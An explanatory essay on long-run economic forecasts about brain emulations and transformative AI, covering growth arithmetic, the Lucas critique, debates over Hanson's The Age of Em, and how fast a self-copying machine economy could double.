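# Long-run economic forecasts about digital minds and transformative AI, and the evidence behind them

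## What these forecasts claim and what extrapolation requires

Long-run economic forecasts about digital minds and transformative AI attempt to describe an economy in which biological humans no longer do most of the work. A digital mind is a mind that runs on a computer. Economists and futurists have studied two main versions of this economy. In one, engineers copy the brains of particular people into software, and the copies do the work. In the other, engineers build artificial intelligence that, with robots it controls, can do nearly everything people now do for pay. Neither economy has existed, so forecasters rely on findings about today's people, firms and growth rates.

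### Two economies outside the record

A whole-brain emulation is a computer model of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to think and act as that person would. The economist Robin Hanson calls such a copy an "em", and his book *The Age of Em* describes a society of them. According to a summary by the Cato Institute, an American think tank, Hanson expects ems to arrive fairly soon and thinks there may before long be more of them than of biological people.

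Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy's long-run pattern, for example by doing nearly all the work people now do. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of economists' models, Trammell and Korinek (2023) use a narrower definition, counting AI as transformative once machines can substitute for workers so closely that adding machines is enough by itself to keep the economy growing. Full automation of production would then raise growth dramatically and push workers' share of income towards zero. In one case, where land and other natural resources keep 5 percent of income, capital owners' share rises from 33 to 95 percent and the long-run growth rate increases more than tenfold.

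Other forecasts give dates. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) presents three scenarios that run to 2030. In the most extreme, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by that year, output grows 15 percent a year, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed.

The em economy lies outside all recorded data because nobody has run an emulation of a human brain. The AI economy does too, though this is less obvious because economists have two centuries of data on machines taking over human work. Throughout that period, people could build machines much faster than they could raise and train new workers, which takes about twenty years per worker. Copying an em or an AI system takes only as long as copying some files and finding a computer to run them on. Both futures remove the slow supply of workers, which has been present in every economy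 anyone has measured.

### Growth rates and doubling times

Economists measure an economy by its output, the total value of the goods and services it produces in a year, and usually state growth as a yearly percentage. Because growth compounds, its long-run effect is hard to see from a percentage. The doubling time, the number of years output takes to double, is easier to picture. For a growth rate *g*, it equals ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*), or about 70 divided by the percentage when growth is slow.

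| Growth per year | Years to double | Size after 15 years (start = 1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 35 | 1.35 |
| 5% | 14 | 2.1 |
| 15% | 5 | 8.1 |
| 30% | 2.6 | 51 |
| 100% | 1 | 32,768 |

The shortcut is inaccurate at the bottom of the table, where it gives a doubling time of 0.7 years instead of 1. Economists commonly use 30 percent a year as the threshold for "explosive growth". The economy quadruples in about seventy years at 2 percent annual growth, and in a little over five years at 30 percent.

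Total output grows at roughly the growth rate of output per person plus the growth rate of the population. In rich countries today, total and per-person growth are close, so the difference rarely matters. It matters a great deal for digital minds. If the number of ems and total output both double every year, output per em stays constant. A forecast that the economy will double every year therefore isn't enough to show whether its inhabitants will get richer.

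### Three quantities behind the growth rate

The labour share is the part of national income that goes to people for their work. The rest goes to the owners of capital, such as machines, buildings and software.

Total factor productivity, or TFP, is output per unit of labour and capital combined. Economists can't observe it directly, so they estimate its growth as a residual, the part of output growth that additional hours, schooling and equipment can't account for. Jones (2016), in *The Facts of Economic Growth*, finds that output per hour in American private business grew 2.5 percent a year from 1948 to 2013, and that TFP accounted for 2.0 points of it. TFP growth fell from 3.2 percent a year up to 1973 to 0.8 percent from 1973 to 1990, and economists still can't explain such changes well. A forecast that extrapolates productivity growth is therefore mostly extrapolating this residual.

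The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input replaces another. For workers and machines, it is the percentage by which firms raise the ratio of machines to workers when wages rise 1 percent relative to the cost of machines. With an elasticity of 0.5, a 10 percent rise in relative wages leads firms to use about 5 percent more machinery per worker.

As machinery per worker grows, labour's share of income rises if the elasticity is below 1, falls if it is above 1, and stays the same at exactly 1. Suppose machinery per worker grows by 1 percent. If the elasticity is 0.5, relative wages rise about 2 percent, because workers are the scarce input and the extra machines are of little use without them. If the elasticity is 2, relative wages rise only half a percent, which is too little to keep labour's share from falling. Trammell and Korinek put today's figure for the whole economy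 at no more than 1. Much of the debate about transformative AI is over whether AI will push it above 1.

### The two regularities

In 1961 the economist Nicholas Kaldor published a list of patterns, now known as the Kaldor facts, that any theory of growth ought to explain. These forecasts bear on whether two of these patterns will continue: output per person grows at a roughly constant rate, and labour's share of income is roughly constant.

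The first has held up well in the United States. In Jones's data, output per person rose from about $3,000 in 1870 to more than $50,000 in 2014 (in 2009 dollars), an average of around 2 percent a year. It grew 1.76 percent a year between 1870 and 1929, and 2.23 percent between 1929 and 2007. Output per person fell by nearly a fifth in four years during the Great Depression, but by 1939 the economy was already passing its earlier peak.

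This steady growth does not extend further back in time. In Western Europe and the United States together, output per person only about doubled between the year 1 and 1820. Trammell and Korinek therefore call constant growth a recent anomaly and see no reason to insist that growth cannot speed up again. That seems right. The historical record is evidence against treating 2 percent growth as a law of nature, but it does not support forecasting 15 percent growth rather than 5 percent, or an acceleration in 2030 rather than 2130.

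The second regularity holds up less well. Kaldor drew the patterns in his article from other people's work on the world before 1950 and presented no systematic evidence for them. Herrendorf, Rogerson and Valentinyi (2019), in *Growth and the Kaldor Facts*, checked the list against American and British data since the Second World War and found that the facts still hold as a first approximation, with exceptions. Growth per worker has slowed in both countries since the 1970s. The British labour share fell in the 1970s and 1980s and then returned to its old level of about two-thirds. The American labour share has been falling since 1990.

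Labor's share of income has kept falling. In the official series for American business outside farming, it peaked at 66.2 percent in late 1960 (Phillips 2026, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*). It was 57.7 percent in early 2020 (CBS News 2026, *This number helps explain why many Americans are down on the economy*) and 53.0 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947 (The Tribune 2026, *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026*). The decline was under way three decades before AI could have been a cause, so the fall alone doesn't show that transformative AI is causing it now.

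Trammell and Korinek give the standard explanation for why labour's share of income has been constant even though machines have accumulated much faster than workers. New technology has mostly made workers more productive, by about 2 percent a year, so the effective supply of labour has kept pace with the supply of machines. On this account, the share has been constant because the two supplies have grown in balance, and that balance depends on machines being poor substitutes for people. If machines stopped being poor substitutes, there would be no reason to expect the share to stay constant.

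### When a measured relation carries over

Suppose a café near a university sells 200 cups of coffee a day at $3, and its owner correctly finds from careful records that each 10-cent price rise reduces sales by five cups a day. What can the owner do with this finding?

The owner can reasonably use the figure to predict the effect of another 10-cent rise next month. Using it for a second branch at an airport is much less reasonable, because travellers there have no other café in sight, while the current customers are students with four to choose from. Researchers call this the problem of external validity, which is whether a finding from one group or setting holds in another. Using the figure to predict sales at $8 is worse still. The customers are the same, but the price is far from any the owner has observed. The line reaches zero cups at $7, so at $8 it predicts negative sales.

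Extrapolation can also fail when a policy based on a measurement changes the behavior that was measured. A coffee shop owner tries a surprise half-price morning, sells 100 extra cups, and decides to make every Monday half-price. Within a month, the regulars have learned to skip Friday's coffee and buy on Monday. The first measurement was accurate, but it recorded how people respond to a surprise discount, and the Monday discount was no longer a surprise.

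Economists call this last problem the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas's *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976). Governments at the time were comparing untried policies by running them through large statistical models fitted to past data. The models' equations summarised how people had spent, invested and set prices. But those choices depend partly on people's expectations, which a new policy changes. In Lucas's words, "any change in policy will systematically alter the structure of econometric models".

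Lucas worked through the example of a tax credit for firms that buy equipment. Managers who believe the credit is permanent treat it as a lasting price cut and want somewhat more equipment, while managers who expect it to end soon rush to buy before it does. With a 14 percent cost of capital and 15 percent yearly wear on equipment, a frequent but always temporary credit has about seven times the effect of a permanent one. For a credit that is typically off for five years and on for one, the ratio is about 4.5. Both figures assume that firms adjust fully within a year, and Lucas conceded that a more realistic lag would probably shrink them somewhat. An economist who used the measured response to one kind of credit to predict the response to the other would get even the rough size wrong.

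Lucas also granted that the models he criticized forecast the next few quarters well, and he expected them to improve. But that success is no evidence of how well they will forecast once the rules change. Similarly, about 2 percent a year has been a good long-run guess for American growth per person since 1870, but that record is little help in predicting growth once whatever produced the 2 percent is gone.

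Lucas suggested starting from something more stable than behaviour, namely what people want and what constrains them, and working out how their choices would change with the rules. This requires an invariant relation, one that stays the same when the surrounding conditions change. A relation can be invariant to some changes and not to others. The café's demand figure may well hold through a rainy week, but it won't hold if the university library gets a free coffee machine.

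Forecasts about digital minds and transformative AI require more invariance than Lucas had to consider. In his tax example, only the rule changes, while the firms and their machines stay the same. Lucas treated shifts caused by new technology separately, in a footnote, where he suggested that they are probably well described by a random walk, which drifts in no predictable direction. AI forecasters need to predict those shifts. Em forecasters instead rely on human psychology staying the same. An em thinks like the person it came from, so psychological findings might carry over, but almost everything around that mind would be new.

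### Four questions for any forecast

Whatever the method, four questions get at most of what can go wrong.

1. What did somebody actually measure? Definitions alone can move the answer. Korinek and colleagues start their scenarios from a labour share of 60 percent "today", while the official business-sector figure is 53. Neither is a mistake, because the share depends on which incomes and which sectors one counts, but a reader who sets one forecast's end point against another's starting point will see a change that isn't there.

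2. What has to stay invariant? In the same model the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5. This is calibration, setting a model's inputs from data or earlier studies, and the value goes back to an estimate across three broad occupation groups. Other estimates range from below 1 to above it. The scenarios need the number to hold while AI takes over as much as half of cognitive work.

3. How far outside the data does the forecast go? The fastest stretch in Jones's table of American growth is 2.55 percent a year per person, from 1995 to 2001. Even with population growth added, 15 percent is several times anything in that record.

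4. What could show the forecast wrong, and how soon? This is often the hardest to answer. Korinek and colleagues say that the muted effects of AI on the labour market so far fit a future of modest change, and fit equally well the first moments of an extreme one. Almost all the difference between their scenarios comes after 2027. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, thinks it distinctly possible that automating intelligence will speed up growth, but expects "weak links", the tasks that remain slow and hold back everything else, to delay it. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) draws from that essay a case for small effects over the medium term. Ten years of ordinary growth would leave such a view untouched.

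### Conditional and unconditional forecasts

Many of the boldest numbers in this field are conditional forecasts, which describe what follows if some assumption holds but not how likely the assumption is. An unconditional forecast predicts what will happen or gives its probability. Trammell and Korinek offer no probabilities for their scenarios, and Korinek and colleagues state that theirs "are not predictions".

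Converting a conditional forecast into an unconditional one requires multiplying it by the probability of its condition, a step that readers and headline writers tend to skip. Suppose a forecaster gives explosive growth an 80 percent chance if engineers build AI that can do nearly all work, and gives such AI a 25 percent chance of being built by 2050. The chance of explosive growth by 2050 through that route is then at most 20 percent, and lower if growth would take time to respond. Better growth theory can improve the 80 percent estimate but not the 25 percent estimate, which depends on engineering.

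Korinek and colleagues also show one way to choose the assumptions behind a conditional forecast. They asked 10,980 American adults when AI would manage various tasks, how widely people would use it and how large the gains would be, then ran the median answers through their model. The result was output about 8 percent higher by 2030 and 4 percent fewer people in cognitive jobs. This is closer to a prediction than the three scenarios, though its inputs are the general public's guesses.

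Hanson predicts unconditionally that ems will arrive before long, which is a claim about neuroscience and computing. His description of their society is conditional on their arrival, so someone who thinks ems are centuries away, or impossible, can still ask whether the economics follows from the premise.

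## Hanson's The Age of Em: social science applied to copied minds

Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, takes one strange assumption, that firms can cheaply run copies of human minds on computers, and applies ordinary social science to it. He covers wages, cooling pipes, marriage, law, religion and swearing. He lists his assumptions before he uses them, which makes it fairly easy to check whether his economics follows from his premise. In *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds* (2012), he told a conference audience that he was trying not to be contrarian or creative.

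### The procedure

Hanson assumes three technologies: fast parallel computers, scans that record the cells of a particular brain and their connections, and a working model of each type of brain cell. Engineers could then build an em without understanding how the brain thinks. In *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, he explained the idea to Andy Fitch by comparing it to moving an old program to a new computer. A programmer writes software that imitates the old machine, and the program then runs as before, even if nobody remembers how it works.

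This is why Hanson treats ems as black boxes. An owner can copy, speed up, slow down or erase an em, and make a few small tweaks to it. Nobody can merge two ems, or cut out the part that handles music and use it alone. Most of the book depends on this assumption, because if nobody can redesign the mind, ems still fall in love, gossip and get tired, and findings about people can still apply to them.

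He then assumes competitive markets with little regulation, because he thinks economists predict best where supply and demand operate freely. He described this choice to Fitch as looking for the keys under the lamppost. He does not claim that such a world would be good, or that governments would leave it alone. He also skips the transition and describes the period after prices and habits have settled.

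He then goes through the research literature, taking the standard finding in each field and working out what it implies for ems. When people do something today and nobody knows why, he assumes ems will do it too. For example, he expects ems to swear because people do. When several answers look equally likely, he tends to pick the one that is easiest to analyse.

### From free copying to subsistence wages

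The book's central result is that wages fall to about the cost of running an em. Suppose a firm pays $60 an hour for a programmer, and an equally good em costs $6 an hour in hardware, electricity and cooling. Anyone with a copy of that em can rent another machine, run another copy and make $54 an hour. People keep adding copies, which increases the supply of programming and lowers its price, until the wage is about $6 and another copy earns no profit. Among humans this process stalls because new programmers arrive so slowly.

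Running the em faster doesn't change this, because Hanson assumes that hardware cost rises in proportion to speed. An em at 1,000 times human speed does 1,000 times the work on hardware that costs 1,000 times as much, so each subjective hour (an hour as the em experiences it) still costs $6.

The wage falls to near the cost of hardware only if rival ems can do the same job. If engineers scanned only one good programmer, that person's copies could agree to limit their numbers and keep the wage at $40. Hanson estimates that enough competition would require about 1,000 scanned people and 1,000 useful mind tweaks. He expects almost all wages would then be within roughly a factor of four of hardware cost. He calls such wages Malthusian, after Thomas Malthus, who argued around 1800 that population grows until workers earn just enough to live on. An em at that wage need not feel hungry or cold,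 since virtual comforts cost little, but it has to work most of the time to pay for the computer it runs on.

This argument depends less on measurement than any other in the book. It requires that employers prefer the cheaper of two equal workers and that someone start a copy when doing so is profitable. Both conditions seem likely to hold for any kind of worker that firms can copy. The law must also permit copying. Hanson concedes that strong global coordination could prevent the outcome, though he thinks enforcement would take intense surveillance. A limit in one country would mostly move the work elsewhere.

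The argument also does not determine the price of hardware. If factories can't build computers as fast as people want to run ems, the rent on a computer rises towards $60 and its owner collects the gain. The em is just as poor, but a biological programmer can still earn nearly $60. Human wages would collapse only as fast as hardware became cheap and plentiful, so Hanson's claim that they would fall very quickly depends on factories producing computers very quickly, as well as on free copying.

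Hanson expects the share of world income that goes to wages to rise, while Trammell and Korinek expect full automation to push it towards zero. Much of that disagreement comes from classifying similar income differently. An em counts as a worker, so its pay counts as wages even though most of it goes to whoever owns the hardware. If an AI system did the same job on the same machine, economists would record the income as a return on capital. Biological humans earn almost nothing from work in either case, and Hanson expects them to live off shares and property, as retirees do.

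### Tired ems

Hanson's inferences about daily life rely much more on measured findings. He cites research finding that mental fatigue lowers performance by about 0.1 percent a minute, and that rest restores it by about 1 percent a minute. An hour of work therefore lowers performance by about 6 percent, and six minutes of rest restore it, so rest takes up about one minute in eleven. Hanson rounds this to a tenth, with an hour or two between breaks, and predicts that firms will design many em tasks to last about an hour.

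A faithful emulation would still have any fatigue caused by the way brain cells respond to prolonged effort, but none from sore eyes, a stiff back or falling blood sugar unless someone simulated the body as well. The research subjects had bodies, so the 0.1 percent figure may well be too high for ems. Workplace rules may matter too, since a bored employee on an hourly wage has reasons to slow down that have little to do with fatigue.

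Copying changes the calculation more than any of this. Hanson expects most em work to come from "spurs", copies made for a short task and then ended or retired at a very slow, cheap speed. A spur that works for one hour and stops never needs a break, and its performance is on average only 3 percent below its best. In his 2012 talk, Hanson described a plumber who starts each day by splitting into a thousand copies. Each does a two-hour job, and all but one then end. The survivor takes the rest of the day off and remembers a life of leisure, although the copies spend nearly all their combined hours working.

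So the tenth of the day spent resting applies only to ems that carry on from one task to the next. For spurs, the fatigue figures alone don't imply a one-hour task. If starting a copy costs almost nothing, an employer would do better by replacing it every ten minutes, except that each new copy needs time to pick up the job and the chance to learn from it is lost. Nobody has measured these effects for a mind that can be copied in mid-task, because no such mind exists.

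### Cities without traffic

Today roughly equal numbers of people live in towns and cities of every scale, and Hanson argues that congestion limits how large the biggest cities can grow. Most ems would work in virtual offices and could meet without travelling, so he infers that em cities could grow far larger and that most ems might live in a handful of them.

Emulation removes the congestion caused by moving bodies through streets, but Hanson argues that signal delay replaces it as a constraint. Two ems can share a virtual room comfortably only if signals travel between their computers faster than the ems can react. Faster minds notice shorter delays, so the maximum distance between their computers shrinks in proportion to their speed.

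| Mind speed (human = 1) | Clock time for one subjective year | Greatest distance for a comfortable virtual meeting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 year | about the size of the Earth |
| 16 | 23 days | 1,000 km |
| 256 | 34 hours | 60 km |
| 1,000 | 9 hours | 15 km |
| 16 million | 2 seconds | 1 metre |

The speed of light will be the same for ems as for anyone else, so this part of the extrapolation is about as safe as an extrapolation can be. But the table also shows how much Hanson's dense cities depend on his guess that ems will typically run about a thousand times faster than people, which is a prediction about what customers and employers will pay for. Ems running at human speed could meet anyone on the planet without noticing a delay, so they would have little reason to crowd together.

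The benefits of crowding are less certain. Economists find that people in denser cities innovate more, and Hanson expects the same of ems. But some of the human gain may come from chance meetings, from changing jobs without moving house, or from young people moving to be near each other. An em could get some of these benefits through a fast connection and might not need the others.

### Peak ages and brand loyalty

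Hanson uses research by Galenson on when artists do their best work. Experimental artists, who work by trial and error, peak at 46–52 as painters, 38–50 as novelists and 45–63 as film directors. Conceptual artists, who carry out an idea they already have, peak at 24–34 as painters, 29–40 as novelists and 27–43 as film directors. Since an employer can copy an em at any point in its life, Hanson concludes that most working ems will be near the peak age for their job, which he generally puts at a subjective age of 50 or more.

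People peak when the gains from experience no longer make up for the losses from ageing. An em can keep gaining experience without ageing, because a computer can hold its simulated cells in the condition they were in on the day of the scan. Ems should therefore peak later than humans, perhaps much later. Hanson does think minds eventually become less flexible with experience, making ems uncompetitive after a few subjective centuries. The peak could then come at a subjective age anywhere from about 50 to several hundred, and the ages at which painters peak don't help much in narrowing that range. Some of the human pattern probably also comes from institutions, since a director may have to wait to make their best film until a studio will pay for it.

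However, Hanson told Fitch that the first ems would come from people at the height of their careers, and that firms would then quickly switch to younger people because they adapt better to a strange new world.

Hanson cites research by Bronnenberg and colleagues showing that people stay loyal to brands for surprisingly long periods, and says this "weakly suggests" that ems will too. Ems would keep human habits, but he also expects them to shop through their clans (all the copies of one original person). That might make them better informed, and better-informed buyers are less attached to brands. Hanson doesn't say which effect would be stronger, so it is hard to see what em behavior would prove him wrong on this point.

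### How confident Hanson is

Hanson puts the chance of his exact scenario at much less than one in a thousand, but he expects his analysis to be relevant to similar futures. He expects it to usefully inform at least 30 percent of future situations if his key assumptions hold, and at least 10 percent when those assumptions are not taken as given. If the analysis were useless wherever the assumptions failed, the two figures would imply about a one in three chance that the assumptions hold.

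In *Review of Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, the futures researcher Anders Sandberg warns that each detail added to a scenario like Hanson's makes it more convincing but less likely to be true. Ten independent details that are each 80 percent likely have only an 11 percent chance of all being right. Hanson's 30 percent figure avoids this problem because its standard is "usefully informed," and a reader can find a scenario useful even when half its details are wrong. That standard also makes the figure very hard to check.

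In a later post on his blog, Overcoming Bias, Hanson quoted the lower figure as 5 percent, possibly from the 2018 revised edition, and then raised it to 80 percent. His new argument was that mental tasks vary so much that ems could keep many of them for a long time despite competition from other software, and that his scenario would still be relevant if ems earned only 10 percent of world income. He offered to bet on it, but the bet starts only when ems become as cheap as a typical human worker, and he left blank both the deadline and the share of income that would count. An 80 percent chance of being right once cheap ems exist is a different quantity from the earlier 5 or 10 percent, although he calls both unconditional.

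### Caplan's audit of five pages

Bryan Caplan, an economist and colleague of Hanson's at George Mason University, estimated in Econlib (2016) that at least 90 percent of the book's details were wrong. He argued that everything depends on which people firms choose to copy, and that no standard theory predicts this choice. He expected firms to choose the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics with little private life, and to treat the copies as slaves. Hanson thought most of the book would hold up even then, and challenged Caplan to check five random pages.

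Caplan drew pages 189, 216, 241, 304 and 336 from the chapters on economics, organization and sociology, and published his comments in *Hanson's Predictions* on his blog, Bet On It. Hanson numbered the 23 passages and did his own count in *Caplan Audits Age of Em*. The table sorts the passages by the reason for Caplan's objection, with a final column for the four that Hanson left out because he thought Caplan had misread them or hadn't really judged them.

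| Page | Caplan accepted | Caplan rejected because he thinks ems would be docile property | Caplan doubted for other reasons | Hanson left out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 189 | Stronger competition speeds growth; firms copy their best teams | Less product variety helps innovations spread | Dense cities help innovation; most innovation comes in small steps | – |
| 216 | Larger cities allow more social complexity | – | Computers can be safe from theft and disease; less congestion means larger cities | Nations merge |
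| 241 | Em lives differ from ours | Clan plans comfort ems; large clans serve mass labour markets | – | How teams share spaces |
| 304 | Brand loyalty lasts | Ems identify with their clan; clans discourage disagreement; clans keep a visual style; ems plead mental illness as an excuse | – | – |
| 336 | Humans live like retirees; few humans can earn wages | Humans' share of wealth shrinks | – | Redistribution among retired humans; humans as outsiders |

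Caplan judged Hanson "only 80% wrong", though he said he wasn't sure how to score the exercise. No count in the table gives 80 percent. Caplan accepted 7 of 23 passages, which would make Hanson 70 percent wrong. Hanson counted 12 rejections among the 19 passages he kept, or 63 percent. He calculated that this would fall to 31 percent if Caplan dropped the idea that ems are literally robot-like, which accounted for six rejections. That calculation counts all six as correct predictions. Excluding them gives 6 wrong out of 13, or 46 percent.

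Eight of the twelve rejections follow from Caplan's own premise about em motives and ownership. In the other four, he doesn't dispute that denser cities innovate more or that most past innovations were small, but he doubts that these findings would still hold for ems. He asks why innovation would still come from many small contributions if most inventors are copies of a few people, and why virtual offices would make cities much larger when telecommuting hasn't. Hanson replied that virtual reality would be a nearly perfect substitute for meeting in person, that about a fifth of ems would do physical work, and that every em needs hardware that somebody has to house. Hanson has the better argument on cities, since video calls today are a poor substitute for meeting in person. His reply on small innovations was weak, as he said only that he had no idea what Caplan was thinking.

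Hanson and Caplan also disagree about what would motivate ems to work. Hanson argued in *Caplan on Age of Em* that the best guide to ems is the few hundred most productive people alive today, who do not work under threat of pain. He added that research on motivation finds such threats useful only for routine physical work. Caplan replied on Bet On It, in a post titled *The Age of Em*, that this research covers workers who are free to quit. He pointed to Stalin's nuclear scientists, who worked in fear of their lives and built a bomb quickly.

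He also explained why slave owners have often used rewards as well as threats. An owner who can't judge what a slave can do sets impossible quotas and ends up punishing good workers. The owner of a thousand copies of one em would know very well what that em can do.

Caplan is right that freedom to quit depends on institutions, and that emulating a brain does not preserve it. His Soviet example supports the claim that ems could be coerced, but not that they would lack personalities and private lives, which six of his rejections require. The Soviet physicists may have worked under terror, but they had both. In *Caplan Debate Status*, Hanson added that the first scans would destroy the original brain, so the first ems would be either volunteers who expected decent treatment or murder victims. He has also argued that owning an em isn't worth much when anyone can hire an equally good one at subsistence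 wages.

An audit like this measures how far one economist agrees with another. Nobody can check the answers, and the sample is only five pages, from three of the book's six parts. Eight of the rejections depend on the same premise, so they are closer to one disagreement than eight. Caplan also accepted vague claims, and three of his seven acceptances came with the comment "Very vague, but ok."

### Would anyone leave the minds alone?

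The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander criticized Hanson's treatment of ems as black boxes. His mostly admiring *Book Review* on Slate Star Codex starts from Hanson's suggestion that ems might accept a tweak to suppress sexual desire, which Alexander says he could already do with enough Paxil, an antidepressant. He expects employers to go further. Stimulants such as Adderall sharpen concentration, but addiction and damage to health limit their use. An em, however, has no body, its owner can reload it from a backup, and engineers could apply the effect only to selected brain regions.

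Alexander also fears that employers could control a worker's reward centre, the circuits that produce pleasure and motivation. Researchers could easily find the right edits to a mind by testing them on thousands of identical copies and restoring any copies that went wrong. The edited workers would never want to think about anything except the task in front of them. Hanson's predictions about romance, religion and rest would all fail for such minds, but his argument about wages would still hold.

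Hanson replied in *Alexander on Age of Em* that Alexander underrates how useful human habits are. Breaks raise productivity whether or not workers are well motivated, so a stimulant that only supplies motivation wouldn't remove the need for them. A wandering mind neglects the current task but notices hidden problems and opportunities. Workers who look after their relationships and watch office politics tend to beat those who only do the task in front of them. Evolution kept these traits because they helped people compete, so Hanson expects engineers to repair and repurpose them.

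This is a good argument against crude editing of workers whose jobs resemble today's. It is weaker for a spur that exists for one hour, which leaves little room for office politics. A commenter under Hanson's post also objected that improving a single em slightly is enough. If that em can do the same work on 10 percent less processing power, for example, its copies can take over an industry.

The length of the era is another problem for Hanson's scenario, which depends on the brain staying too complicated to redesign throughout. He expects the age of em to last a year or two by the calendar, but researchers running at a thousand times human speed would live through a thousand years or more in that time. His predictions look safer for the early part of the era, which he says is the part he is describing, but nobody knows how long that part would last.

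### Karnofsky's shorter list of assumptions

Holden Karnofsky, a philanthropist who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, borrows much from Hanson in *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal* (2021) but drops most of the detail. He finds *The Age of Em* "overly specific" and doubts that a real world of digital people would have much in common with it. He reasons instead from the fact that people can copy software exactly, run it at different speeds and control everything about its environment.

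He argues that copying and speed could produce unprecedented economic growth. Control of the environment could end disease and violence if things go well, or give some people unlimited power over others if they go badly. He also thinks a society could become permanently stable, because digital people needn't age and whoever runs their world could program it to reset whenever a ruler was about to lose power. These claims are about what becomes possible, and they don't depend on evidence such as how quickly painters peak.

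One of Karnofsky's arguments undermines Hanson's method. He thinks social science progresses slowly because researchers can rarely run clean experiments. A digital person could copy themselves, have the copy meditate for several years at high speed, and compare the two. If he is right, the em economy would soon have far better findings about minds than the early twenty-first-century ones Hanson cites, and people would change their habits and institutions to fit.

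Karnofsky's companion piece, the *Digital People FAQ* on Cold Takes, sketches one detailed world, though he warns that the rest of his argument doesn't depend on it. In that world, digital people have full legal rights, and nobody may create one without a prepaid contract to keep running it, perhaps until a hundred years after the original person's birth. The sketch is a useful test of Hanson's conclusions because competition could still push wages down to the cost of a copy, but that cost would now include decades of guaranteed existence. Workers who exist for only an hour, on whom much of Hanson's account of em life depends, would be illegal or extremely expensive.

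Karnofsky's forecast has fewer ways to be wrong than Hanson's, but it is less useful for planning. Hanson's includes details such as roughly where to put the fast computers in an em city.

### AI came first

In the book, Hanson assumed that AI would be less than halfway to human abilities when ems arrived. AI has moved far ahead of that, but nobody has emulated a human brain. Emulation research has also sped up, partly because of AI. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust report, which estimated that mapping the 70 million neurons of a mouse brain could take up to 17 years and cost $7–21 billion for human proofreading alone. The essay now estimates about five years and $100 million, because of better microscopy, coloured labels for individual neurons and software that traces them automatically. Its author expects the first human emulation within the next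 few decades. Karnofsky guessed in 2021 that advanced AI would be the most likely way to get digital people soon.

Hanson hasn't withdrawn the scenario. A summary of his 2023 talk by the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes emerging technologies, describes the same method and subsistence wages, with the age of em beginning perhaps in the next century. He spoke again under the book's title at a 2026 event in Puerto Rico, according to the institute's page for *The Age of EM* (2026). In *AI is Acceleration*, a February 2026 post on Overcoming Bias, he wrote that recent events hadn't taught anyone much more about AI's social effects. The post applies the wage argument to AIs and mentions ems in brackets. Once AIs can replace nearly all human labour, he expects human wages to fall to what an AI costs to run, well below what a person needs to live, and he advises people to insure against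 losing their jobs.

The argument still holds for AI because it doesn't depend on the workers being human, although Hanson's findings about fatigue, clans and romance do. Developers also retrain and modify AI systems all the time, so the black-box assumption is false for AI from the start.

By the same logic, ems that arrive late would struggle to compete. If an AI can write a program on $1 of hardware and an em needs $6, nobody will pay to run the em. Hanson's expectation that ems would win back work from computers therefore holds only if ems can do many valuable tasks on less hardware than AI. His reasons for thinking they can are theoretical, mainly that evolution integrated the brain's abilities better than programmers integrate software, and he wrote them before the AI systems of 2026 existed.

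## Factory copying times and how fast a machine economy could double

Hanson's argument about growth in *Brain Emulation Economies* (2015), like his argument about wages, applies to any worker that a factory can make. An economy that doubles its machines today gets far less than double the output, because it has no extra workers to run them. This is an example of diminishing returns to capital. If factories could produce workers as fast as machines, both could double together, and output would roughly double with them. Growth would then depend on how quickly factories can build more factories. Hanson concludes that an em economy "might double in a month, week, or even faster".

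### How long a factory takes to copy itself

In a passage of *The Age of Em* that Scott Alexander quotes on Slate Star Codex, Hanson says machine shops and factories take one to three months to make machines that match their own in quality, quantity, variety and value. He adds that engineers had already sketched systems that could copy themselves almost completely in 6 to 12 months. With further innovation, he thinks, the economy might double every "year, month, week, or day".

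The one-to-three-month figure covers only the work done inside the shop. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) reprints much of a 1980 report by William Bradley, a consultant to NASA, on whether an ordinary machine shop could make every part of every machine in it. He thought it could, given skilled operators and supplies that included electric power, motors or drive belts, abrasives, and steel rods and plates. If robots replaced the operators, the shop would also have to bring in the robots' computer chips.

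The robot maker Fanuc came close to a self-copying factory in 1981, when it opened a Japanese plant in which robots built other robots with few people present. According to Freitas and Merkle, the plant cost $38 million, and the company expected it to make about $70 million of robots and other equipment in its first year. At that rate, the plant would make equipment worth its own cost in about six and a half months, which is its implied copying time. But the $70 million was a forecast, and it includes the value of any parts and materials the plant bought. The plant failed commercially and closed, and Fanuc did not revive the idea until 1998.

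The 6-to-12-month designs are even weaker evidence, because they are engineers' calculations for systems that nobody has built. Freitas and Merkle quote one proposal for factories on the Moon and in space that projected doubling times "as short as two months" and pilot plants by 2000.

### Drawing the boundary

If capital alone produces output, which is roughly the case once factories make the workers too, growth follows from simple bookkeeping:

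growth rate = share of output reinvested × output per unit of capital − depreciation

Depreciation is the share of capital that wears out each year. Suppose an economy produces $100 billion a year and has capital worth three years of output, or $300 billion. It reinvests half its output, which adds $50 billion of capital, and loses 5 percent of its existing capital, or $15 billion, to depreciation. Capital grows by $35 billion, or 11.7 percent. Output grows at the same rate and doubles in a little over six years.

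| Capital is worth | 20% of output reinvested | 50% reinvested | 100% reinvested |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 years of output | 1.7% growth, doubles in 42 years | 11.7%, 6.3 years | 28.3%, 2.8 years |
| 2 years of output | 5%, 14 years | 20%, 3.8 years | 45%, 1.9 years |
| 1 year of output | 15%, 5 years | 45%, 1.9 years | 95%, 1 year |

The top left cell closely resembles a rich country today, where three-quarters of investment replaces what wears out. Such a country can't move along the row just by saving more, because it would run out of workers. Automation removes that obstacle, but even an economy that reinvested all its output would fall just short of the 30 percent threshold for explosive growth if its capital were still worth three years of output.

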